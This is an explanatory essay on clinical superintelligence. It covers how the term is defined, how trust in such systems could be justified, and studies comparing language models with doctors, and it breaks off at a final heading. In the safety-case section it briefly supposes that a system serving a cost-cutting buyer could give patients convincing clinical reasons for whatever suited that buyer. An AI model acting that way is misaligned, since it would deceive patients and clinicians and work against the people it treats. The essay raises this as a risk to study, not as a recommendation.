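# Clinical superintelligence: what would justify trusting it, and whether existing technology is enough

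## What is clinical superintelligence, and what would it mean to trust it?

Clinical superintelligence, also called medical superintelligence, is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does the cognitive work of medicine better than the best human clinicians. Cognitive work is the talking and thinking a doctor does to find out what is wrong with a patient and decide what to do about it. It excludes surgery, nursing and the physical examination. Most current attempts to build such a system start from large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text and are the basis of familiar chatbots.

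Nobody has settled what evidence would justify relying on clinical superintelligence, or whether present techniques can produce that evidence. Some argue that they can't yet. Others respond that a system only needs to do better than the care patients get now, and that current care has a lot of room for improvement. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol (2026) cites an estimate by Johns Hopkins researchers that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year. Topol is enthusiastic about medical AI, but he still writes that LLMs are not ready for broad medical use.

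### The work in question

A fifty-year-old woman comes to an emergency department, breathless since the day before. The doctor first takes her history, asking when the breathlessness began, whether one leg has swollen and whether she has just been on a long flight. The doctor then weighs the diagnoses that fit, such as a clot in the lung, pneumonia, a heart problem or a panic attack, and chooses tests. A scan would show a clot, but it costs money, exposes her to radiation and may reveal harmless abnormalities that then need investigating. If she does have a clot, the usual treatment is a blood thinner, which can cause dangerous bleeding, so the right choice depends on her other illnesses and the risks she is willing to take. Follow-up lasts for months, and wrong diagnoses are often discovered during that time.

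Examinations leave out most of this. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, a post for Microsoft's AI division, argue that multiple-choice licensing exams reward memorisation and make AI systems look more competent than they are. They prefer to test sequential diagnosis, in which a doctor or an AI system starts from a patient's first complaint and chooses questions and tests step by step. Each test adds a notional cost. This is much closer to work in an emergency department, but it stops at the diagnosis and so doesn't assess treatment or follow-up.

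Human diagnostic skill depends on experience and setting as well as reasoning through a list. According to the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Towards a Medical Superintelligence*, an account of a talk by the physician Adam Rodman, research from the 1970s found that experts often reach the right diagnosis faster than novices. Their advantage comes from "scripts", patterns learned from experience of how a disease usually appears, rather than from following more steps. Rodman added that surroundings, emotions and colleagues' notes in the record also shape the decision. A comparison with a "doctor" might therefore test one person alone with a written case, or the same person in a hospital with a radiologist down the corridor, and there is no reason to expect the same score in both settings.

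### Better than which doctors?

People who use the word "superintelligence" about medicine may be making any of four claims:

- The system is better than an average doctor. Testers can check this by giving the same cases to the system and to a fair sample of doctors, then scoring both against a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct, such as a biopsy result.
- The system is better than the best specialist in the field that the case belongs to. The test is similar but harder to run, since somebody must first find the best specialists, and the top scorer in a small group may just have had a good day.
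- The system is better than a panel of specialists who can confer, as hospitals already arrange for difficult cancers.
- The system is right about things that medicine does not yet know.

A good result on one of these can be mistaken for a good result on another. Suppose there are ten specialists, each of them right about 90% of cases in their own field and 30% of cases in the other nine. On a test with equal numbers of cases from all ten fields, each scores 36%. A system that gets 70% in every field would beat all of them on that test, but it would lose to each specialist in that specialist's own field, and to a hospital that sent each case to the right specialist. King and Nori write that no single physician can span the full range of their test cases, whereas AI can combine breadth with depth and so outdo "any individual physician" across many aspects of clinical reasoning. That may well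 be true, but it leaves open whether AI or a cardiologist is better at handling heart failure.

For many conditions, no biopsy or scan gives a final answer, so testers use an expert panel's verdict as the reference standard. Such a test cannot show that a system is better than the panel, because it counts every disagreement with the panel as an error, even when the system is right.

Modest examples of the claim about unknown things already exist. Topol uses the term "superhuman vision" for software that reads a patient's age and sex, and signs of anaemia or kidney disease, from an ordinary electrocardiogram (a trace of the heart's electrical activity), or that estimates a person's future risk of Alzheimer's disease from a photograph of the retina. Experts cannot see these things in the same trace or photograph. Doctors can confirm the anaemia the same day with a blood test, but checking the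 Alzheimer's prediction takes years, and Topol says that findings of this sort need further validation before they reach practice. Success here also doesn't imply the other kinds of superiority, since software that detects anaemia from a heart trace may be unable to recommend a treatment.

Some tasks also limit how far a machine can surpass people. Yudkowsky's 2016 glossary entry *Superintelligent* ranks machine performance within a domain from subhuman through par-human and two grades of superhuman to optimal, where no improvement is possible. At logical noughts and crosses, a superintelligence plays optimally and still cannot beat a careful person. Parts of medicine have a similar limit. The correct infusion rate for a drug follows from arithmetic, so a machine can improve on a competent doctor only by being faster or making fewer mistakes. There is room for anything like superintelligence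 only in the uncertain parts of medicine, where it is also hardest to tell who was right.

### How the term reached medicine

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. In his view, companies and the scientific community did not qualify, because they are not single intellects and do many things worse than one person does. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he also excluded IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, because it was smart in only one narrow domain. He added that "domain-specific 'superintelligences'" would be worth exploring too, before returning to the general kind.

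In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler (2015) explored narrow superintelligence as a way to make AI safer. Developers would start with a learner that contains almost no knowledge and teach it only what its task requires. They could then have a superintelligent theorem prover, or a designer of hypersonic aircraft, that had never learned anything about language or politics. Such a system would lack much of what it needs to make and carry out its own plans in the wider world. Drexler also recognized that people might combine safe, specialized systems into a larger system that is risky.

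Microsoft brought the idea to medicine in June 2025, although King and Nori use the term "medical superintelligence" only in their title and never define it. Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who heads the same division, came closest to a definition that November in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He expects "expert level performance" across the full range of diagnostics, and capable planning and prediction in working clinical settings. This is an oddly low bar, since earlier in the essay he describes superintelligence as going far beyond human performance. In a remark that Topol quotes, Suleyman sets a different bar, that models be better at diagnosis than "the vast majority of expert clinicians", which is above the average but below the best. The two Microsoft texts also differ on how doctors scored on the company's test. King and Nori give 20% as the average of 21 practising doctors on a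 set of famously hard published cases, while Suleyman writes that human doctors "max out" at about 20%, which treats the average of a small group as the limit of what even the best doctors can do.

Suleyman shares Drexler's hope that a domain-specific superintelligence would be easier to contain. But although the Microsoft system has a specific purpose, it works by coordinating general-purpose LLMs, which were trained on text about politics and many other subjects. It got its best results with one of OpenAI's models. Drexler's argument for safety relied on leaving such knowledge out, so it gives little reason to think this system would be easier to contain.

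Others define the term differently. In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), at Princeton, define it by depth, as outperforming the best human experts in a specialised domain. Their examples include proving unsolved conjectures and developing new drugs for rare cancers. They trained a mid-sized LLM on 24,000 reasoning exercises generated from a database of medical facts and the links between them. In their headline results, it beat other AI models on their own multiple-choice test covering 15 categories of disease. They claim only a step towards medical superintelligence, which is fair, because beating other models at multiple choice is far from outperforming experts or discovering a drug.

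Louis-Antoine Mullie is chief AI researcher at Doximity, an online network for American doctors. His *LLMs Alone Won't Bring Us Medical Superintelligence* (2026) defines medical superintelligence by three properties. The system must improve itself by learning from its failures, it must preserve established knowledge while it changes, and physicians must govern what counts as progress. The definition doesn't include how a system scores against doctors, so a self-improving system might qualify while still worse than most doctors, and a model that can't improve itself would not qualify even if it diagnosed better than every living doctor.

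So readers can learn very little from the term alone about what somebody has built. In the strict sense, it means a system that is better than the best clinicians at all of their cognitive work. This sense is the hardest to support with evidence. It is also where trust matters most, because a doctor checking such a system would usually be less capable than the system.

### How a language model answers, and how to score it

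An LLM works on text cut into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, based on all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the network, which developers adjust by training it on a huge quantity of text and then, usually, by further training that favours answers which people or automatic checks rate highly. Generating an answer doesn't involve looking up a diagnosis in a reference work unless developers attach a tool for that. Because the software normally picks pieces partly by chance, the same question can get different answers each time it is asked.

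Suppose such a system assesses 1,000 breathless patients for a clot in the lung. Every patient also has a scan, which testers use as the reference standard for scoring the system.

| | Clot on scan | No clot on scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| System clears the patient | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 810 out of 900, also 90%. Overall, the system is correct for 900 of the 1,000 patients. A system that cleared everybody would also be correct for 900, but it would miss every clot, so overall accuracy alone is of little use to a doctor.

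Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the system reports 90% confidence each time it flags a patient, it is badly overconfident despite its respectable sensitivity and specificity, because only 90 of the 180 flagged patients have a clot. A well-calibrated system would have reported 50%. Calibration alone is not enough either. A system that gave every patient in this group a 10% chance of a clot would be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying who has one.

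All these figures apply to one particular group of patients. In a family practice where only 10 breathless patients in 1,000 have a clot, the same system would flag 9 patients with a clot and 99 without one, assuming sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. Only one flag in twelve would be right, compared with one in two at the hospital, so a stated confidence of 50% that was correct there would mislead the family doctor. This is a mild example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used on. In a worse shift, sensitivity would fall too.

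### Justified trust and the safety case

Trust in a system is justified when there is enough evidence for relying on it, given the harm its errors could do. Patients can also trust a system because it is polite, or because a hospital they like has bought it, but neither reason justifies the trust. A program that proposes dates for routine check-ups needs less evidence than one that sends a breathless woman home. The same software might deserve trust as an adviser but not in autonomous use, where its decisions take effect without a clinician reviewing them first. King and Nori say their own work has no approval for clinical use and still needs evidence from real clinical environments.

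Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and the railways present this kind of evidence in a standard form called a safety case. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the clot detector, it might run as follows.

- Claim: in this hospital's emergency department, the system may decide without review which breathless adults need a scan.
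- Argument: the main danger is a missed clot; the system misses fewer clots than the department's doctors do; and a nurse telephones every patient sent home the next day, in time to catch most of those it misses.
- Evidence: a trial in the department that compares the system with its doctors, records of what happened to the patients sent home, and an audit of the telephone calls.

Press releases tend to omit the argument. A test score is evidence, but someone still has to explain why performance on those cases is relevant to next week's patients. Setting out the steps also lets critics challenge a specific one. They may doubt the trial, or accept it but deny that next-day calls come soon enough. The two sides can also see where they disagree, which is often over the meaning of "acceptably". One side would compare the system with the department's current doctors, while the other would also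 want a limit on the worst harm it could do.

For a system that claims to outdo the best clinicians across medicine, the top-level claim would have to rest on at least five others.

A clinical superintelligence would have to be competent across all the patients it is meant for. Suppose that five of the ten missed clots in the table were in pregnant women, and that no other pregnant patient had a clot. Sensitivity would still be 90% overall, but zero for pregnant women. Mullie also warns that a recommendation can improve average outcomes while becoming unsafe for a particular population.

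Serious harm would have to be rare. Sensitivity and specificity give every mistake of a given type equal weight, but one missed clot may dissolve by itself and another may kill. The worst errors may also be hard to anticipate. Bostrom suggested that artificial intellects might easily avoid some human errors but be prone to others that "not even the most hapless human would make". If he is right, experience of how doctors go wrong is a poor guide to where testers should look.

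The system would need some ability to detect its own limits. Calibration is a large part of this, but an accurate estimate of uncertainty is of little use unless the system acts on it, for example by asking the patient another question, ordering another test or calling a human. The claim has to cover unusual cases as well as typical ones, and unusual cases are inherently rare in any test data.

Its behaviour would have to stay stable after updates. Evidence comes from one version of a system, but developers replace versions often, sometimes several times a year, and an update that raises the average score can still break something that used to work. This requirement is hard to reconcile with Mullie's definition, because a system that changes itself after every failure is no longer exactly the one that passed the trial. He recognises this and wants verified facts and calculations to stay fixed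 while the rest evolves. That would protect the dose of the blood thinner but still let the judgement about who needs a scan drift.

Finally, however capable the system was, it would have to pursue the patient's interests. King and Nori built theirs to work within a set budget, because otherwise it might order every possible test regardless of cost, discomfort or delay. That is sensible, but whoever sets the budget also decides how much to spend to avoid missing a clot, and the patient does not see that budget. Bostrom worried that the developers of a superintelligence might give it the limited goal of serving its creators or "those who commissioned it". In medicine the buyer could be a hospital or an insurer trying to contain costs, and if the system knew more than any doctor, it could give convincing clinical reasons for whatever suited the buyer.

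## Do current systems already outperform doctors, and at what?

Current systems mostly outperform doctors on written cases. Since 2024, several teams have given LLMs and practising doctors the same cases, and the models have usually been better at diagnosis and often at planning what to do next. However, nearly all the doctors were generalists, and some worked under restrictions that no hospital would impose. Researchers who checked for dangerous advice as well as correct diagnoses have also found a good deal of dangerous advice from the models.

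### Microsoft's step-by-step cases

The 20% score for doctors that King and Nori publicised comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025). The team used 304 consecutive teaching cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. In each, experts discuss a real patient with a baffling illness before the journal gives the answer. The team cut each case down to an opening of two or three sentences. One begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, low blood oxygen and cloudy patches on his lung images. A doctor or an AI system can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

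A separate LLM, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and answers each request. It releases only what a doctor could have learned from that question or test, and it refuses vague requests. The published cases don't contain every result a player might ask for. At first the gatekeeper replied "not available" when a result was missing, but this hinted that the request wouldn't lead to the diagnosis, so the team had it invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians read 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

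OpenAI's model o3 scores each final diagnosis from one to five. A four, which counts as correct, means that the disease is right and treatment would be much the same even if a detail is missing. Doctors on the team scored 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with o3 on five. They thought o3 was too strict on four of those. The team also calculates the cost of each case, using $300 per visit plus the price of every test on a large American health system's 2023 list.

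Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single LLM play five doctors who debate each step. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after every finding. Another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes. In the most accurate version, several panels work on the case separately and another panel chooses among their answers.

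| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the lead over the doctors comes from o3 itself, which scored 78.6% with only a short prompt. Having it play a panel of five doctors added about three percentage points, too few to be sure that the gain was real, but cut costs by 40%. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ran up $3,431 in costs, including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. The simulated panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, learned that the patient had swallowed some, and confirmed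 it at a total cost of $795.

The doctors' score needs careful interpretation. Of the 21 doctors, 17 were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists, and their median experience was 12 years. In practice, most of them would have sent patients like these to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also barred them from using search engines, AI tools and other online sources, because the answers are online. This was sensible, but it left the doctors relying on memory, while the model had been trained on a large part of the medical literature. The doctors spent an average of 12 minutes on each case, whereas a hospital might work on such a patient for weeks. The best of them got 41% right, about twice the figure Suleyman gave as the limit for doctors.

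Memorisation could have inflated the models' scores, since they may have read the journal in training. The team guarded against this by keeping the 56 newest cases aside, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The systems did at least as well on those as on the rest. (The doctors saw only those 56.)

A bigger limitation is that every patient in the test has a disease notable enough to publish. None are healthy or have a harmless complaint, so the team could not measure false positives. A system that diagnosed a rare tumour in every patient with a headache would be penalised here only for the cost of the tests it ordered, but it would do a lot of damage in a family practice.

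### Real records from an emergency department

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks and includes patients who were not chosen for being interesting. Adam Rodman is one of the senior authors. Most of the work used OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, and the doctors' scores on the written cases came largely from earlier studies.

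Some of the gaps between o1-preview and doctors were large. In five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, against 34% for doctors using conventional resources and 41% for doctors using GPT-4. On 20 teaching cases, senior doctors wrote up their reasoning perfectly 28 times in 80 attempts, and o1-preview did so 78 times. On the *New England Journal* puzzles, this time with the whole case provided at the start, o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its list 78% of the time and put it first 52% of the time.

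Other results were closer. On six diagnostic cases never publicly released, o1-preview scored 97% and doctors with conventional resources scored 74%, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance, so chance could explain it. The model also showed no significant advantage at listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must at least consider when a patient first arrives. This is probably the most relevant measure in the paper for anybody deciding whether to rely on a system, but the comparison used only 18 answers from the model and could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

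The team also tested how well the model estimates the chance of a disease before a test and after a positive or negative result. Earlier researchers had asked 553 practitioners for the same estimates in five primary care cases, and an expert panel had worked out reference answers from the literature. The model's estimates varied much less than the practitioners', which ranged widely, and it was far better at revising the chance of poor blood supply to the heart. But overall it was only modestly better than GPT-4, an older model.

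The emergency department experiment covers 76 randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers took each patient's record as it stood at three moments and gave it, unedited, to o1, GPT-4o and two senior internal medicine doctors. Each produced a list of possible diagnoses, cut to five at most. Software put the lists into a common format, and two other doctors, who had worked out the true diagnosis from the complete record, marked them without knowing who had written which. The blinding worked well, since one marker answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94% when asked whether a list came from a person or a machine.

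| Record frozen at | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

These are the shares of patients for whom the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it. At the nurse's assessment, o1 was right for 51 patients and the better doctor for 42. By admission, o1 led by only two patients, and the differences were no longer significant.

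So o1 had its clearest advantage when there was least to go on. That is impressive, but a real doctor at that point would talk to the patient, which nobody in the experiment could do. The admission scores have a different problem. According to the methods in the team's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the later records included the treating doctors' own assessments and plans, so both o1 and the doctors it was compared with got credit partly for agreeing with someone who had examined the patient. The preprint also explains that the sample came from people whom the hospital went on to admit, so we can learn little from this experiment, or from Microsoft's, about false alarms in people who could have gone home.

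Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They point out that emergency doctors mostly decide who needs attention first, where each patient should go and what to do immediately, and that an accurate list of diagnoses doesn't settle these decisions. The preprint's title included the word "superhuman", but the published paper's title and abstract don't. They still write in its abstract that the model outperformed doctors "in all experiments", which is generous given the six unreleased cases and the cannot-miss diagnoses.

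### Counting dangerous advice

Terrible advice can accompany a correct diagnosis, and good advice a vague one, so *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) scores what AI systems recommend. Its benchmark, updated in 2026, has 100 cases across ten specialties. The cases are based on messages that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists when they were unsure what to do, and the researchers changed details to protect privacy.

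Each case has a long list of things a doctor might do, with 4,249 across all cases. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 (should never happen) to 9 (must happen). The scoring counts both doing something harmful and leaving out something necessary as harm. Either counts as potentially severe only if all three doctors rated it at that level.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose, speaking to her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with the dose, but giving it more slowly and with preventive medicines.

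Wu and colleagues found that 20 recent LLMs and four commercial clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard to spot because a plan that lacks a vital test reads as smoothly as a complete one. The researchers also wrote ten variants of each case by changing details that should not have affected the advice, such as an item of medical history. Every model did worse on the variants.

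A doctor who did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, so even the worst model was safer than inaction. Wu and colleagues emphasize this comparison. It matters for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but most patients would otherwise get a doctor's advice, which is a much harder standard. However, the automatic marking was strict and often counted an action as missing when the system had only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The researchers warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm in real clinics.

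The comparison with doctors uses a single score that combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate. Recall, R, is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Both give more weight to actions with more at stake, in the ratio 1 to 8 to 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm. The combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

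The formula gives a low score to a plan that omits a vital action, even when everything in the plan is right. In a case with one vital action and two minor ones, a plan that includes only the two minor actions and makes no bad recommendations has a precision of 100%, but its recall is 2/26, or about 8%, and its F1 is 14%.

By this measure, many AI systems working alone outscored 101 American generalists, including those who could consult an AI assistant. The test was fairer to doctors than Microsoft's, because even those without AI could search the internet and use reference works. But the scoring may still favour the AI systems. The researchers drew up the list of possible actions by asking eight LLMs for good and bad suggestions, so a doctor might get no credit for a sensible idea that none of the models had proposed. Busy doctors also probably leave routine advice out of a written plan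 even when they would give it in practice, whereas an LLM writes it all down.

Chatbots have also given unsafe answers to patients' questions. Draelos and colleagues put 222 such questions to four chatbots and found 5% to 13% of the responses unsafe, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on using LLMs to grade medical harm. The chatbots included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now much weaker than the best models, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

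### General chatbots or clinical tools?

On NOHARM, clinical tools that search medical articles and guidelines before answering performed best, beating the four strongest general models. Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues found the opposite ranking in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The paper's *Peer Review File* shows how much that ranking depends on the test.

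The first draft compared three general models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two popular clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. It used 1,000 items from two public benchmarks, one of medical knowledge and one of conversations about health. OpenAI had built the conversation benchmark, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest. A reviewer called this circular. The reviewer also objected that the public questions might have been in the general models' training data, and that the researchers had typed questions into the clinical tools by hand but queried the general models through their programming interfaces.

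The team replied with a new test of 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked during ordinary work. Twelve doctors rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system produced each one. Updated versions of the three general models scored between 3.52 and 3.62. OpenEvidence scored 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17, slightly below the AI summary at the top of a Google search (3.27). All twelve doctors rated the general models higher. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts.

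The choice of questions weakens this evidence. Clinicians had originally typed them into a version of GPT that their hospital provides. People ask a chatbot questions they expect it to answer well, and they may take others to a reference tool. All 100 questions also came from a single institution. A fairer sample would have included questions that doctors had asked the clinical tools.

Some of the conflict may also come from how researchers accessed the tools. Wu and colleagues used programming interfaces for the clinical tools, and when they also tested some products by hand, the scores were lower in every available comparison. Their instructions to be thorough helped the general models but made the clinical tools worse. The scoring also differed, since NOHARM checks for specific actions while the New York doctors graded clarity as well as correctness. Neither ranking looks reliable enough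 for a hospital to use in choosing a product. No doctors answered the New York questions, so that paper doesn't show whether either kind of system outperforms them.

### Speaking and seeing

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns text. Google's medical conversation system, AMIE, has to get its information by talking to someone. Tu and colleagues tested it on patient actors in a 2025 *Nature* paper and scored it on diagnosis and on qualities such as empathy. In a pilot for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), AMIE and primary care doctors consulted with patient actors by text, audio and video. An automated grader scored each consultation against a checklist for that case.

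| | AMIE: text | audio | video | Doctors: text | audio | video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 78% | 78% | 82% | 58% | 78% | 73% |
| Perception and examination | 43% | 52% | 70% | 26% | 38% | 55% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 93% | 90% | 98% | 75% | 80% | 76% |

AMIE reasoned better than doctors in every format. But the first row shows that doctors were 20 points behind at taking a history when they had to type, and nearly matched AMIE when they could speak. Typing handicaps doctors, who are used to talking with patients, so some of AI's lead in any text-only comparison may come from the format. Microsoft's doctors also worked through a chat window.

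AMIE and the doctors were both weakest at perception and examination. Even with video, AMIE missed about 30% of what the checklist called for. The doctors missed more, but the pilot was small and the margins of error on the two video scores overlap. The pilot also relied on automatic scoring and on actors, who can describe a pain but usually don't have the illness that causes it. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), real clinic patients typed their symptoms to AMIE, and its diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of primary care doctors.

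High scores on medical imaging benchmarks deserve particular suspicion. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did well on such benchmarks without access to the images, and in which models confidently described images they had not been given. A model can often guess the answer from the wording of the question, and a good score on a test that allows this would not justify letting it read scans.

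### Which kind of "better"?

These scores are for specific models, most of them now old. *Science* published its o1-preview results about 19 months after OpenAI released the model. By then Wu and colleagues were testing GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has released newer models since. Diagnosis has very likely improved further. On the *New England Journal* puzzles, o1-preview found the exact or a very close diagnosis in 89% of 70 cases, against 73% for GPT-4, and on Microsoft's version o3 beat GPT-4o by almost 30 points. Progress elsewhere is less certain, so although newer models may well be safer, they need to be tested. Brodeur and colleagues found no clear gain over GPT-4 on cannot-miss diagnoses, and Wu and colleagues note that improvements in complex management have been inconsistent.

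The results are good evidence that current systems are better than an average generalist at written diagnosis, and fairly good evidence that they are better at written management plans. This evidence comes from hard or serious cases, in which the patient definitely has something wrong. The studies offer very little evidence about routine complaints such as coughs and sore backs, where most of the skill lies in knowing when not to intervene.

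Current systems have not been shown to outperform the best specialists. Microsoft recruited only generalists for comparison. In NOHARM, specialists wrote the answer key, so a system could at best agree with them. The Boston experiment came closest, because its internists read about patients being admitted to medical wards and intensive care. But it included only two internists, and they were not chosen for being the best in the country.

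None of the teams compared a system with a group of specialists who could confer, although Nori and colleagues ask whether they should have. Their cases suggest that such a group would be hard to beat. In each of the 304 cases, doctors had eventually reached a diagnosis firm enough for the journal to print as the answer, while the best version of MAI-DxO got about 44 wrong. So 20% is a poor estimate of what doctors can do when they work together. Hospitals don't necessarily solve every case like these, however, because the ones they never solve rarely become teaching cases.

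There is also no evidence here that these systems are right about things medicine doesn't yet know, because the answers counted as correct all came from doctors, whose verdicts are also flawed.

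## How rare must serious errors be, and how many cases would show it?

The safest system in the NOHARM tests still made a potentially severe error in about one case in 35. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on the standard. It would be unacceptable for an airliner, but doctors also make serious mistakes, and patients still do better with a doctor than without one. The standard also determines how many test cases are needed, from a few thousand to many millions.

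### A guarantee or a human baseline?

People who want near-certainty often point to aviation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is this strict because fleets are large. One aircraft would have to fly for over 100,000 years to reach a billion hours, but at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

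A doctor who sees 4,000 patients a year and makes a fatal error with one in 10,000 will kill one about every two and a half years. A system with the same error rate and 100 million consultations a year would kill 10,000 people a year. But if doctors with that error rate would otherwise have handled those consultations, just as many people would have died. So scale alone doesn't justify holding the system to a stricter standard.

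The case for a human baseline is that waiting also causes deaths. Suppose current care seriously harms 30 patients in 10,000 and a new system would harm 20. During every year spent trying to prove that the system harms only one, ten more patients in 10,000 are seriously harmed than if it were in use. Littlewood and Strigini, who are very strict about aircraft, accept this argument for robotic surgery. They write that human surgery is so prone to failure that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, partly because it could operate where no surgeon could.

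The argument is strongest where there is no doctor. Every AI system in NOHARM was safer than doing nothing, but those cases came from doctors who already thought the patient might need a specialist. For someone with a cold, doing nothing is nearly always right, and a system that sends them for a scan is worse than no system. Patients described as having no doctor can also often see a nurse or pharmacist, or a doctor after a three-week wait, so a fair test has to compare the system with the care they would otherwise have got.

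A human baseline has a weakness too, because an average can hide who gets hurt. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) point out that a system with acceptable average quality is still dangerous if its worst errors fall in high-risk cases. Their paper is conceptual and has no data, and they have ties to a company in the field. Supporters of the baseline can answer this objection by requiring the system to match current care in every group, but that takes far more evidence.

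Nobody can provide a literal guarantee. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini write that nobody ever knows with certainty that a system's failure rate is below a given figure. The realistic alternatives are therefore a fixed ceiling on serious errors and a comparison with available care. A hospital could use both, demanding better results than its doctors get and also setting a ceiling on the worst errors. Littlewood and Strigini add that society may decide to accept a looser ceiling at first, but they want it to make that political choice about risk openly, without pretending that the evidence proves more than it does.

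### How often are doctors wrong?

Estimates of the baseline rate of diagnostic error are less reliable than their frequent repetition suggests. *The Frequency of Diagnostic Errors in Outpatient Care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) puts the rate at about 5% of American adults a year, or 12 million people. It combined three earlier studies in which reviewers searched medical records for missed opportunities to make a diagnosis. Two used software to pick out suspicious records, such as those of patients who unexpectedly came back soon after a visit, and the third examined lung cancer cases. Reviewers who know how a case ended can easily find clues that were much less obvious at the time, but they can't find errors that left no trace in the record.

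The estimate of nearly 800,000 deaths and permanent disabilities that Topol cites comes from *Burden of Serious Harms from Diagnostic Error in the USA* (Newman-Toker and colleagues, 2023). It is a calculation rather than a count of actual patients. The researchers multiplied the number of Americans who develop each of a set of dangerous diseases, such as stroke, sepsis and lung cancer, by published rates of misdiagnosis and of serious harm, then extrapolated to all other diseases. Their plausible range was 598,000 to 1,023,000, and more conservative assumptions gave 549,000.

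The same group's earlier review, *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, 2022), estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error and 0.3% lead to serious harm from one, including about 250,000 deaths a year. Emergency doctors' organisations publicly objected that the overall rates came from a few small studies outside the United States. The death estimate depended on a single death among 503 patients in Canada. One death in 503 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.005% and 1.1%, or between 6,500 and 1.4 million deaths in 130 million visits a year.

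The error rate also depends on which patients are counted. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that 4.4% of people with one of the main dangerous diseases suffer serious harm from misdiagnosis. That is about fifteen times the rate for all emergency visits, because most visitors have no dangerous disease to miss. A company could therefore make its system look much safer than doctors by comparing the system's error rate for all visitors with the doctors' rate for stroke patients. A fair comparison requires the same kind of patients in the same place, with the same people judging the errors.

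### The rule of three

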